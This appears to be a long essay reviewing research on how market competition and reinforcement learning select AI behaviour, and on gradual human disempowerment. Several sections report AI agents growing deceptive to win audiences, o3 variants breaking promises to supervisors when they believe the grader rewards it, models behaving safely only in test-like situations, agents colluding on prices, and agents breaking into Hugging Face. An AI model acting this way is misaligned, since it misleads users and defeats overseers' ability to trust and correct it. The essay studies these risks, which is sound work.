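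Financial markets passed the limits of human reaction years ago. Using share prices recorded to the millisecond, the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues report 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in individual stocks between 2006 and 2011 in a preprint, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012). In each, the price moved at least ten times in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8% in less than 1.5 seconds. For comparison, a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds just to realize that her king is in checkmate. *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2013) argues that trading faster than humans can react is a different kind of behavior, not just a faster version of the old one.

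Johnson and colleagues explain the jumps by crowding. In their model, each trader uses recent price movements to choose whichever of its strategies has done best lately. A program that has to act within milliseconds can't use much price history, so it has few strategies to choose from. If programs use only the last three movements, the model contains just 16 different strategies, so 1,000 programs average more than 60 per strategy, and those using the same one buy or sell at the same moment. When traders are slower and use more information, there are more strategies than traders, so crowding is rare. Johnson and colleagues accept that other explanations may fit the data, which did not identify who was trading.

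The case partly supports the reply that machines also correct errors quickly. In one crash shown in the preprint, the price fell for 25 milliseconds and then recovered before anyone could have intervened. The preprint suggests that an automatic response by the exchange or other trading programs probably caused the rebound.

But competition between trading programs did not get rid of the jumps. A later study, *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash*, reports that about a dozen still occurred every day in the US stock market, close to the average rate in the earlier data. Some market participants had stopped tracking them because they were so common.

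Larger disturbances can be hard to learn from. On October 15, 2014, the price of US government bonds swung sharply within minutes. According to *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance*, the official inquiry examined individual participants' trades and found no clear, single cause. If a failure comes from interactions among many programs, selection may have no single bad rule to remove.

These were mostly simple programs, and a hospital can't regain lost expertise the way a price can rebound. The evidence also concerns how existing programs behaved and includes little about which ones firms later copied. It does show that a market can operate for years in a way that nobody designed and nobody can supervise in real time.

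### How fast AI development is moving

AI development is still far slower than this, but it is speeding up, partly because of AI itself. The most detailed outside study so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

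Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Still, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

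Doubling the pace matters even if people still approve every model. A harm that takes five years to appear still takes five years, but developers make twice as much change in that time. If they are aiming at a slightly wrong target, they will have moved further toward it before anyone sees the results.

Evaluation also takes time. METR's team spent 11 weeks on its assessment. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR published that judgment on November 5, sixteen weeks after the date it covered.

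## What behavior does competition favor in experiments with AI agents?

Since 2024, several teams have rerun the history of small populations of language models with different selection criteria. Nobody can do this with the history of the company whose models METR studied.

### Winning customers, voters and followers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o mini commented on them and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the message that most of the audience preferred. In one version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

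The trained models next competed against their untrained versions, while GPT-4o checked the messages for false or harmful content. These are the results for the version with comments:

| Setting and problem | Model | Contests won against the untrained version | Messages with the problem, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
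| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In five of the six rows, falsehoods became more common, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. A post about a bombing reported 80 deaths when the article reported at least 78. Campaign statements also became more populist. The exception is Llama on social media, where its posts won more often and contained less disinformation.

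The sales result is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training. The version that gained 6.3 points in sales raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%, which is within the variation between repeated checks. The counts are also small. In the table, Qwen made about 13 misleading pitches in 1,024 instead of 9, and its sales hardly increased.

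El and Zou compared the trained models only with untrained ones. A model might drift toward exaggeration whenever it trains on its own writing, regardless of which messages the audience picks. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would have tested for this.

The results also depend on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and education instead of by short biographies, misrepresentation and populism still rose, by 18% and 19% on average. But disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behavior fell slightly. So there is fairly good evidence that competition for approval favors exaggeration, but mixed evidence that it favors outright falsehood.

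El and Zou also tested the sales result on people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), so the gain in persuasiveness was real. But these people only read the descriptions and didn't receive the products, so they couldn't check whether, for example, a watch case described as silicone was actually silicone.

### Selfish and collective agents

A misleading pitch harms the customer who chooses it, but an agent can also be very good for the person who chooses it and harm everyone else. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined this situation in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games, with either a "selfish" or a "collective" attitude, and then to turn the strategies into code. Each game lasts 20 rounds, and players see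 only how many others cooperated in the previous round.

In the public goods game, each player keeps one unit or contributes it to a pool, which doubles and is shared equally among all players. In the collective risk game, everyone receives two units if at least half the players contribute one; otherwise, the contributions are lost. In the common resource game, players harvest a shared stock, such as a forest, at a moderate rate or at twice that rate. The stock recovers fully if everyone harvests moderately, but a single round in which everyone harvests at the faster rate destroys it permanently.

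Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. After at least four games, each user compares results with a randomly chosen peer and may copy that peer's model and attitude. The probability of copying is

1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is the peer's payoff minus the user's own, on a scale from 0 to 1. Users with equal payoffs copy each other half the time, and the largest possible advantage raises this to 73%. Users know which model and attitude a peer has chosen but not what strategy it follows, so a strategy can spread without anyone understanding it, as Hayek's third premise requires.

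The table gives averages for the last 100 of 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0% when the players' total payoff is the lowest possible and 100% when it is the highest.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

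The large groups show a race to the bottom. In a public goods game with 64 players, someone who contributes a unit gets back only 2/64 of it, or about 0.03 units. Selfish agents therefore earn more than the collective agents beside them, so users switch to selfish agents and the pool shrinks. When nobody contributes, each player earns one unit per round instead of the two they would earn if everyone did. No user can prevent this decline by staying with a collective agent.

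Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection probably explains why small groups kept more collective agents. If half of all agents are collective, a random group of four has a 1 in 16 chance of being entirely collective. For a group of 64, the chance is about 1 in 18 billion billion. All-collective groups do very well, so other users copy their members, even if most collective agents in mixed groups do worse than the selfish agents beside them.

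The Price equation suggests that this can't be the whole explanation. In randomly formed groups, the fraction of variation that lies between groups (F_ST) is about one divided by the group size, or 25% for groups of four and 1.6% for groups of 64. In the public goods game, a contributor gives up one unit to produce two, so agents that always contributed would gain overall only if F_ST were above 50%, and would lose even in groups of four. But the collective strategies tend to contribute only if enough others did in the previous round, which limits their losses among selfish players and lets them do well together.

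Willis and colleagues also raised the number of games per generation from 4 to 16, which should average out the luck of being in a good group. The collective share in small groups hardly changed (40% in the public goods game and 54% in the common resource game), so how the strategies respond to one another may matter more than lucky groupings.

Small groups did not always favor collective agents either. The simulation occasionally changes a user's attitude at random, which by itself would leave about half the users collective. Compared with that baseline, competition slightly favored the collective attitude in the common resource game but worked against it in the other two. The choice of model also mattered. In small groups sharing a resource, 84% of users ended up with Gemini, split almost equally between collective and selfish attitudes, and welfare was high because even Gemini's selfish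 strategies did not exhaust the resource.

In these simulations, agents can't talk, build a reputation or punish anyone, and users care only about payoffs. Willis and colleagues present the results as a sign of possible risks, not as a forecast.

### Cooperation through reputation

Agents in an earlier experiment did have reputations. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 agents play a game in which one agent can give some of its wealth to another, who receives twice the amount. No two agents meet twice, but a donor can see what the recipient gave in its last turn as donor, and how the recipient's partner in that turn had behaved before. After 12 rounds, the richer half survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own, and the game starts again, for ten generations in all.

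The outcome depended on the model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average wealth rose over the generations. With GPT-4o, it declined slightly in all five runs, and with Gemini 1.5 Flash, several runs improved and then collapsed. These models are now old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones. Runs with the same model could also end very differently, which is the more lasting result. Claude's agents became cooperative in three runs out of five. In those runs, the first generation gave away between 50% and 54% on average, while in the other two it gave 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation doesn't develop when initial giving is below some threshold. If so, the customs that survive depend partly on small chance differences in the first generation.

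Each run contained a single group, so cooperation couldn't spread by one group outcompeting another. Cooperation could spread only if donors gave less to stingy recipients, which serves the same function as the punishment that stabilizes human customs. The more generous agents were more likely to survive in six generations of the best Claude run, compared with two generations of the best GPT-4o run.

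Vallinder and Hughes also let agents spend some of their own wealth to destroy twice as much of another agent's. Such a rule can help one population cooperate but badly harm another. Claude's agents used this power in 0.06% of encounters and became richer on average, while Gemini's used it in 14% and became much poorer.

The experiment does not establish how much selection contributed to the spread of cooperation. New agents revise the survivors' strategies, and Claude may tend to make those strategies more generous whichever agents survive. In that case, cooperation would spread mainly through biased copying rather than selection.

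### When the market checks the answers

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included a control for biased copying. Its 20 agents all run Claude Sonnet 4.6 and do arithmetic with five-digit numbers for pay. They differ only in their system prompts (standing instructions). Every agent starts with 1,000 units and earns 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer costs 500 units. In the other, mistakes cost nothing, but the agent pays one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes.

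When an agent goes bankrupt, a language model replaces it by rewording the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. In the control, two agents disappear at random each round, and their replacements descend from randomly chosen agents.

| Condition | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
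| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random removal | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The first row is the clearest case so far of competition favoring something customers want. Agents in this market lose money unless they answer at least 80% of the questions correctly, so careless agents went bankrupt, and prompts that asked for step-by-step work and double-checking spread.

Charging for tokens had the opposite effect. An agent that writes 309 tokens loses 209 units per round and is bankrupt after five rounds, even if all its answers are right. Prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" spread instead. The model needs to write out its working to get the right answer, so selection for brevity removed both the working and the accuracy, even though nobody penalized accuracy. In eight of the ten runs, every agent at the end descended from a single founder.

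In the control, which had no selection, accuracy rose to 67%. This suggests that rewording tends to make prompts more careful, although the rise was not statistically significant over ten runs. Rewording may explain part of the improvement in the first market. In the second market, selection had to overcome any such tendency.

The agents never learned how the market paid them and received no feedback, so they had no opportunity to scheme. The result therefore supports the assumption in Harris's model that a harmful trait can spread without a motive. But the experiment used one model and one kind of task, and the customers kept paying for wrong answers. A business with 10% accuracy would normally lose its customers. Pilgrim and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that in many kinds of work nobody can check the result, or nobody does.

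### Training as a selection process

Selection also takes place inside a single model during training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to the same task, a grader scores them, and training makes the better-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For one common method, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the gain in a behavior's weight per batch of training as

Δθ = κη · π · Ā

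Here π is the share of answers that show the behavior, Ā is how far those answers score above average, and κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. The behavior becomes more likely as its weight θ, which is on a logarithmic scale, increases. A behavior that appears in 1% of answers with an advantage of 1 gets the same increase in weight as one that appears in half of them with an advantage of 0.02. A behavior can therefore spread with only a slight advantage if it is already common, but needs a large one if it is rare.

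*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a similar equation with added random terms and notes that it resembles the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how types spread in a population. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation to track traits that training selects even though the reward doesn't target them. The loss of accuracy in the market that charged for tokens is the same kind of side effect.

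Training might select for a tendency to please the grader, which is hard to detect because graders usually reward what users want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by teaching models false information. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, while the other copy's documents swap these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

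The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% when they said it rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version's honesty depended largely on what it had learned about the grader.

In a wider set of 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average, though unevenly. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to replicate the finding with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but found no such effect.

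Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning, because working out what the grader will reward is useful in almost any task. In the simple mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to prevail, even if it starts out rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, provides a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

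Seeking reward doesn't always lead to bad behavior. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026), who also worked on the o3 study, gives the example of a model that could rig a test but refrains because it expects a grader to notice. The model behaves well for as long as it expects someone to check. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes models that learned to appear safe only in test-like situations or to overstate how reliable their answers were. In some cases, their ordinary scores stayed the same or improved as these shortcuts spread.

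### From the laboratory to the market

Training and markets select behavior in formally similar ways. *Alignment by Socialization* adopts a selection model from Brennan and Lo's 2011 work in which the reward can come from an automatic scorer or from human users, and the behavior that survives depends on what they reward. We can therefore learn about real markets from the experiments only to the extent that real customers reward the same behavior that the experiments do.

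Customers often learn more about a product than a laboratory audience does. Suppose a false claim raises the share of shoppers who buy a watch case from 50% to 56%. If more than about 11% of those buyers return it, and buyers who got an honest description keep theirs, the honest seller ends up with more sales, so competition favors honesty. El and Zou accept that real users might penalize invented facts. But voters can't quickly reverse their choice of candidate, and people who share a false post may never learn that it was false.

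Sellers also face rules that the simulations leave out. When El and Zou tried to train a model on election material through OpenAI's service, the company blocked the job. They report no similar restriction on training models for sales or social media.

In other respects, real markets may be harsher than the experiments. The agents in Pilgrim's market could not plan, whereas commercial agents can often work out what customers reward. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a bidding experiment by Ying and colleagues (2026) in which agents rewrote their own instructions, began misrepresenting their abilities, and won more contracts as a result. The users in Willis's experiment changed agents gradually. When Willis and colleagues made them respond more strongly to payoffs, the share of collective agents generally fell.

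Markets also give agents opportunities to cooperate against people. In Tian (2026), another study that Pilgrim and colleagues cite, two competing sellers used shared strategic guidance from a language model to coordinate their prices. Vallinder and Hughes also warn that agents able to sustain cooperation might use it to fix prices. The problem extends beyond prices. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 cooperated even though they were meant to work separately.

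## Would selection still favor people if AI ran firms, states and culture?

Agents in these experiments competed for customers, voters and users, so those people, or the programs standing in for them, still had some influence over what spread. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that firms, governments and cultures have served people fairly well largely because they could not run without workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI takes over those roles, institutions could keep prospering while people slowly lose their influence over them, even if no AI system seizes power.

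On this account, people influence institutions in two ways. They do so explicitly, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. They also do so implicitly, because an institution works badly if it neglects the people it depends on. A factory owner who cares nothing for his workers still has to pay them enough to turn up and be fit for work. Implicit influence is easy to overlook because no large society has ever been without it. Hayek's argument needs it, since it can make successful rules good for people even if nobody understands the rules.

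### What tied institutions to people

Most people's income comes from wages. Firms pay wages because they need workers, and workers spend the money on things they want, so other firms can grow by supplying those things. If AI does the work, firms can grow without selling much to people. For example, a mining company can sell metal to a chip maker, which sells chips to a data center, which sells computing power back to the mining company. People without wages have less to spend, so their wants have less effect on what firms produce, and they may have to compete with data centers for land and electricity.

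Governments have needed people for taxes, administration and defense. A ruler who impoverishes his subjects loses revenue, and soldiers ordered to fire on a crowd may refuse. Automated tax collection, administration and policing would remove much of this pressure. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil and so depends less on what its citizens produce.

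*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) extends the comparison with oil states to states that would tax AI capital instead of workers. It cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, but goes too far in describing most citizens of such states as living in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman spend heavily on their citizens while giving them little say in government. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, probably because it was one long before it found oil. The comparison therefore supports the narrower claim that a state is under less pressure to treat its citizens well when it doesn't need their work. It may still treat them well, depending largely on the institutions it had before it had the money.

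Culture has depended on people to pass it on. The Shakers, an American religious community, required celibacy, so they could replace their members only by converting or adopting outsiders. They had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have almost died out. Customs that left people unable to work or raise children tended to disappear similarly, though usually more slowly. If AI systems write a creed's sermons, answer its doubters and pass it on to other AI systems, the creed could keep spreading after it has ruined the people who believed it. Firms also already pursue audiences in ways that are bad for those audiences, such as making entertainment hard to put down, and AI could make these methods more effective.

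Kulveit and colleagues expect these changes to reinforce one another. When a firm mistreats people, they can turn to the government, and when a government mistreats them, they can try to change public opinion. But firms with more money can buy more political influence and pay for more of what people read. If people's influence over firms, governments and culture weakens at once, they will find it harder to use one to correct another.

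### Growth without people thriving

Hayek measured success by growth in population and wealth. This was already a rough guide to welfare, but population growth and wealth growth could not diverge very far while people produced the wealth.

In an example with invented numbers, three towns each start with an output of 1,000 units a year, give part of it to their residents, and reinvest the rest at a 10% return. In the first town, the residents do the work and need most of the output to stay healthy and train their children. In the other two, AI does the work.

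| Town | Residents' share of output | Growth per year | Output after 20 years | Residents' income after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do the work | 70% | 3% | 1,806 | 1,264 |
| AI does the work, residents keep a share | 20% | 8% | 4,661 | 932 |
| AI does the work, residents get nothing | 0% | 10% | 6,727 | 0 |

The first town can't gain much by cutting its residents' share, because hungry and untrained workers produce less. An AI-run town could reinvest anything it gives its residents. Competition between towns therefore favors the third, where the residents must leave or starve. If other towns copy the richest one, its rules will spread.

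People can do very well without working, provided they keep a claim on the output. The second town's residents are behind the first town's at 20 years, but they overtake them after about 27 years because their town grows so quickly. However, this growth does nothing to secure their claim, and the town would grow faster if they had no claim.

Hayek could reply that the third town fails his test because its population has disappeared. This is right if population means people. But his theory was also supposed to explain which rules prevail, and the third town's rules prevail without any people to follow them. For human groups, a single measure could track both what spreads and human numbers reasonably well, but here he would have to choose between them.

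Measuring both human population and human wealth would still miss some losses. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilization. Depending on AI or delegating decisions for a time would not be enough to meet its definition; people would also have to lose every realistic way to regain their influence. Such a society would be a success by Hayek's measure, and its prosperity would hide the fact that nothing kept its rules responsive to its members anymore.

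### A model of AI that depends on people

Kulveit and colleagues give reasons and historical comparisons but no formal model. Lo and Zhao's model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) can be used to test one part of the argument, that being needed protects people. The model concerns AI lineages, but it could apply to a chain of AI-run firms that all use the same system. It extends the model of copies that fail together, in which a lineage does best when some of its copies behave differently from the rest.

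Each copy of an AI system is either aligned or self-directed. An aligned copy spends a fraction c of its resources on a service to people, such as public health work, while a self-directed copy spends everything on making more copies. These labels describe only behavior, so neither kind of copy has to intend anything. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes between three months and a year. Most generations are normal, but with probability p, a failure hits every copy in the lineage at once, such as a fault in the model they all run on.

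After a shared failure, a copy can recover in two ways. It leaves h_A copies through its own repairs, and h_H more if people restore it. People restore an aligned copy with probability s and a self-directed copy with probability 1 − s. Lo and Zhao call s the targeting accuracy. At 50%, people help both kinds equally, and at 100% they help only aligned copies. If m is the number of copies a self-directed copy leaves in a normal generation, the averages are:

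| Behavior | Copies left after a shared failure | Copies left in a normal generation |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | s·h_H + h_A | m(1 − c) |
| Self-directed | (1 − s)·h_H + h_A | m |

Aligned copies therefore lose a little most of the time and gain after a failure, provided that people help them preferentially. The share of aligned behavior that gives a lineage the fastest long-run growth is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

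Selection favors no aligned behavior if the result is negative and only aligned behavior if it is above 1. The term p/c is the value of alignment as insurance, which rises when failures are common and falls when helping people takes a lot of resources. The second term is the help that mistakenly goes to self-directed copies. The third term is the lineage's ability to repair itself, which reduces the need for insurance.

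Lo and Zhao give a case in which a shared failure strikes in 2% of generations and alignment uses 10% of a copy's resources. Even with perfect targeting and no self-repair, selection favors aligned behavior only 20% of the time. To see why the figure isn't higher, suppose exactly one failure occurs in 50 generations. A lineage with no aligned copies dies out, while one with only aligned copies survives but ends up about a thirteenth the size of a lineage that is 20% aligned, because every copy also spent 10% of its resources on alignment in the other 49 generations.

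Applying the formula to other values gives the favored share of aligned behavior:

| Targeting accuracy | No self-repair | Self-repair at 10% of human help | Self-repair at 20% of human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
| 90% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Aligned behavior survives only above a minimum targeting accuracy,

s_min = [(1 − p)c(1 + h_A/h_H) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p]

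and only while self-repair, relative to human help, stays below

h_max = (2s − 1)p / [(1 − p)c] − (1 − s)

In Lo and Zhao's case, aligned behavior survives only if people target their help with more than 85.5% accuracy, even when the AI lineage can't repair itself. Once self-repair reaches about 20% of human help, no aligned behavior survives, however accurate people are. So selection could fail to favor serving people even while the lineage still gets most of its repairs from them.

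### Why dependence is not enough

An AI lineage can depend completely on people without gaining anything from treating them well. If it improves public health, more engineers may be available after the next failure, but they will be available to its competitors too. This is Vanberg's free-rider problem, with AI lineages in place of human group members. People's help selects for aligned behavior only if they direct enough of it to the copies that behave that way.

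Rewarding copies in normal times works better than rescuing them after failures. If people give a favored copy an extra fraction B of its normal yield, selection favors fully aligned behavior whenever (2s − 1)B is at least c, where s is people's accuracy in judging copies and c is the fraction of yield lost by behaving well. With 90% accuracy and a 10% loss, a reward of 12.5% is enough, whereas the same accuracy supports only 8% aligned behavior if people help only after failures. This is the most hopeful result in the model, and it resembles a customer who keeps paying for good service. It still requires people to control something the lineage needs and to tell good behavior from bad.

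An AI lineage can end its dependence on people by investing in its own repairs. Lo and Zhao compare how much protection a lineage gets from using a unit of resources to serve people or putting it into backups and repair tools. With 95% targeting accuracy and an alignment cost of 10%, each unit used to serve people returns nine times its value in human help. Selection favors serving people as long as self-repair returns less than that. Once self-repair returns more, the share of aligned behavior that selection favors drops straight to zero, so a small technical improvement could end a relationship that had looked stable for years.

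A lineage can also become less dependent on people just by growing. Suppose people have a fixed number of engineers to send after a failure, and a copy's own repairs are at first worth 5% as much as the help people can offer it. If the number of copies doubles, each can expect half as much help, so its own repairs are now worth 10% as much. In Lo and Zhao's case, aligned behavior disappears once the number of copies has slightly more than quadrupled, even though the repair tools are no better. If self-directed copies can also keep multiplying without human help, aligned behavior disappears permanently.

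### Why people might stop choosing carefully

Targeting help takes work because someone has to find out which systems served people and withhold help from the others, even when a self-directed system would be useful. Lo and Zhao suppose that some people do this work and the rest help indiscriminately. If everyone benefits equally from the resulting good behavior, people who avoid the work do better than those who do it, and careful targeting dies out.

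Giving some of the benefit only to the people who do the work can save the practice, but only if enough of them take part from the start. In the case above, even perfectly accurate targeters would have to make up more than 71% of the population before selection favored any aligned behavior. With a smaller share, they take on the burden of targeting and gain nothing. Once they pass the threshold, more targeting produces more aligned behavior, which can make targeting worthwhile for more people.

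People may also lose the ability to refuse AI. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao consider people who can either rely on AI or keep skills that work without it. Keeping the skills puts people at a disadvantage, but protects them when AI fails. Selection favors a share of independent people equal to the chance of an AI failure in their lifetime divided by the size of that disadvantage, up to 100%.

Suppose being independent of AI puts people at a 30% disadvantage, and AI goes through 50 generations in each human one. If AI fails in 1% of its generations, selection favors independence for everyone. If it fails in 0.2%, selection favors independence for only 32% of people. In Lo and Zhao's example, people need a 40% share to restrict self-directed systems effectively, so more reliable AI could leave people less able to control it. Lo and Zhao note that this resembles gradual disempowerment, because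 nobody decides to give up control.

### When some help is too little

Suppose selection does favor some aligned behavior. People may still need more of it than selection provides. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned behavior speeds up human population growth, self-directed behavior slows it, and both effects get stronger as AI becomes more common relative to people. People keep growing in number only if the aligned share exceeds

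f_req = (harm − own growth) / (benefit + harm)

Harm and benefit are the effects of misaligned and aligned AI behavior at a given level of exposure to AI. Own growth is how fast people would multiply without AI, divided by the highest level that exposure can reach. If harm and benefit are both 3 and own growth is 0.6, which are invented values, at least 40% of AI behavior has to be aligned. In the 2% and 10% case, people could get only half that share even with perfect targeting. The systems would still help people some of the time, and an observer might take this as a sign that things were going well.

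In the model, the human population falls toward zero if the AI population can outgrow it without human help. If AI depends entirely on human repairs, a shrinking human population makes fewer repairs, the next failures destroy much of the AI population, and people recover. Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because the machines depended on them. Complete dependence protects people from extinction in the model, but it does not guarantee kind treatment.

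In intermediate cases, chance affects the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, in which people's ability to help grew with their numbers and AI could also repair itself. In 52% of the simulations, the favored share of aligned behavior rose high enough within ten human generations to secure human growth. One of these runs had five shared failures during the first human generation, compared with only one in a run where people declined toward zero. The five early failures held back the AI population long enough for the human population to grow, which made human help more valuable.

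### How far to trust the model

Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of values. In their main range, selection favored enough aligned behavior in 2.4% of cases, even though they assumed AI could not repair itself. A 20% reward in normal times raised this to 36.4%. More favorable ranges for failures, costs, accuracy and the required share together raised it to 99.7%, even without rewards. These figures mainly show that the result is very sensitive to the assumptions. They are not probabilities, because nobody knows how often such failures will occur or how much good behavior will cost.

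The assumption that copies of the same system behave independently is especially generous, because copies of one model often behave alike. The insurance works because some independent copies happen to be aligned when a failure comes. If all copies act the same way in each generation, a lineage can't insure itself by mixing aligned and unaligned copies, and selection favors either complete alignment or none. In the 2% and 10% case with perfect targeting, complete alignment then wins only if self-repair is below about 0.6% of human help, compared with a limit of 20% for independent copies.

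The model also usually assumes that AI behavior moves at once to whatever selection favors, but in three simulated cases the median time to get close ranged from 12 to 45 human generations, or at least 300 years. Firms and governments would change a great deal in that time. Good behavior can disappear much faster when people help indiscriminately. If it reduces a lineage's growth by 5% per AI generation, and there are 50 AI generations in a human one, a fully aligned lineage shrinks by about 92% relative to a self-directed one within one human generation.

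Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they assume the effects of AI on human population growth rather than deriving them from production, consumption or the distribution of resources. They also leave out most of what affects whether an AI system is reproduced, including the companies that own it and the people who buy from them. So the model can show that dependence alone would not make selection favor people, but not that existing institutions will fail to do so.

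### Owners, voters and consumers

The best objection to gradual disempowerment starts with ownership. Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people may stop earning wages, but points out that somebody will still own the firms. AI systems could invest on their owners' behalf, and competition would not force the owners to give them property. Even if AI systems did earn wages, copies are cheap to make, so competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems. Governments could also tax the income heavily and give it to people. With money, people would still choose which films, news and companions to pay for.

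Davidson expects this to concentrate power in a small number of capital owners, executives and officials. He doubts that these people would lose power too, unless the AI systems were misaligned, meaning that they didn't do what their owners want. In his view, a few dozen people with truthful AI advisers should be able to see the danger and agree to avoid it. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

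He is probably right that *Gradual Disempowerment* does not explain well enough how the last few powerful people would lose control. But Hayek's argument weakens long before they do. If selection follows the wishes of a few thousand owners, a rule's survival is evidence only that it suits them, as it would be if landlords judged disputes with their own tenants. Whether those owners eventually lose power matters enormously for other reasons, but it has little bearing on whether everyone else should trust the rules.

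Ownership also needs someone to enforce it. A worker who loses her savings can go back to work, but a person who lives entirely on dividends has nothing to fall back on if a government stops protecting those dividends. People can also keep formal authority after losing real authority. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, though he has no say in how much they collect or how the government spends it. But English kings lost much of their power openly, through a civil war, an execution and a revolution, and people facing a similar loss would probably notice.

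Voters provide a second safeguard. *How to Count AIs* (2026) responds to the objection that corporations run by AI could come to control much of the economy by arguing that people would still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Governments might even be able to tax such corporations more heavily than people, since taxes may discourage people from working, while an AI system may have no use for leisure. This is a good answer as long as elections determine what governments do. But we have little experience of democracies in which governments didn't need voters' labor and consent, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that elections have worked partly because of that need.

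Davidson concedes most about culture. He agrees that cultural evolution has so far had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, and that AI could remove this limit. He suggests that consumers might impose a new one, because people exploited by addictive AI would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy those who were flourishing. This selection by imitation would favor people if they could recognize flourishing. But culture also affects what people admire. Someone who has grown up with a flattering AI companion may think a friend with difficult human relationships is the one doing badly.

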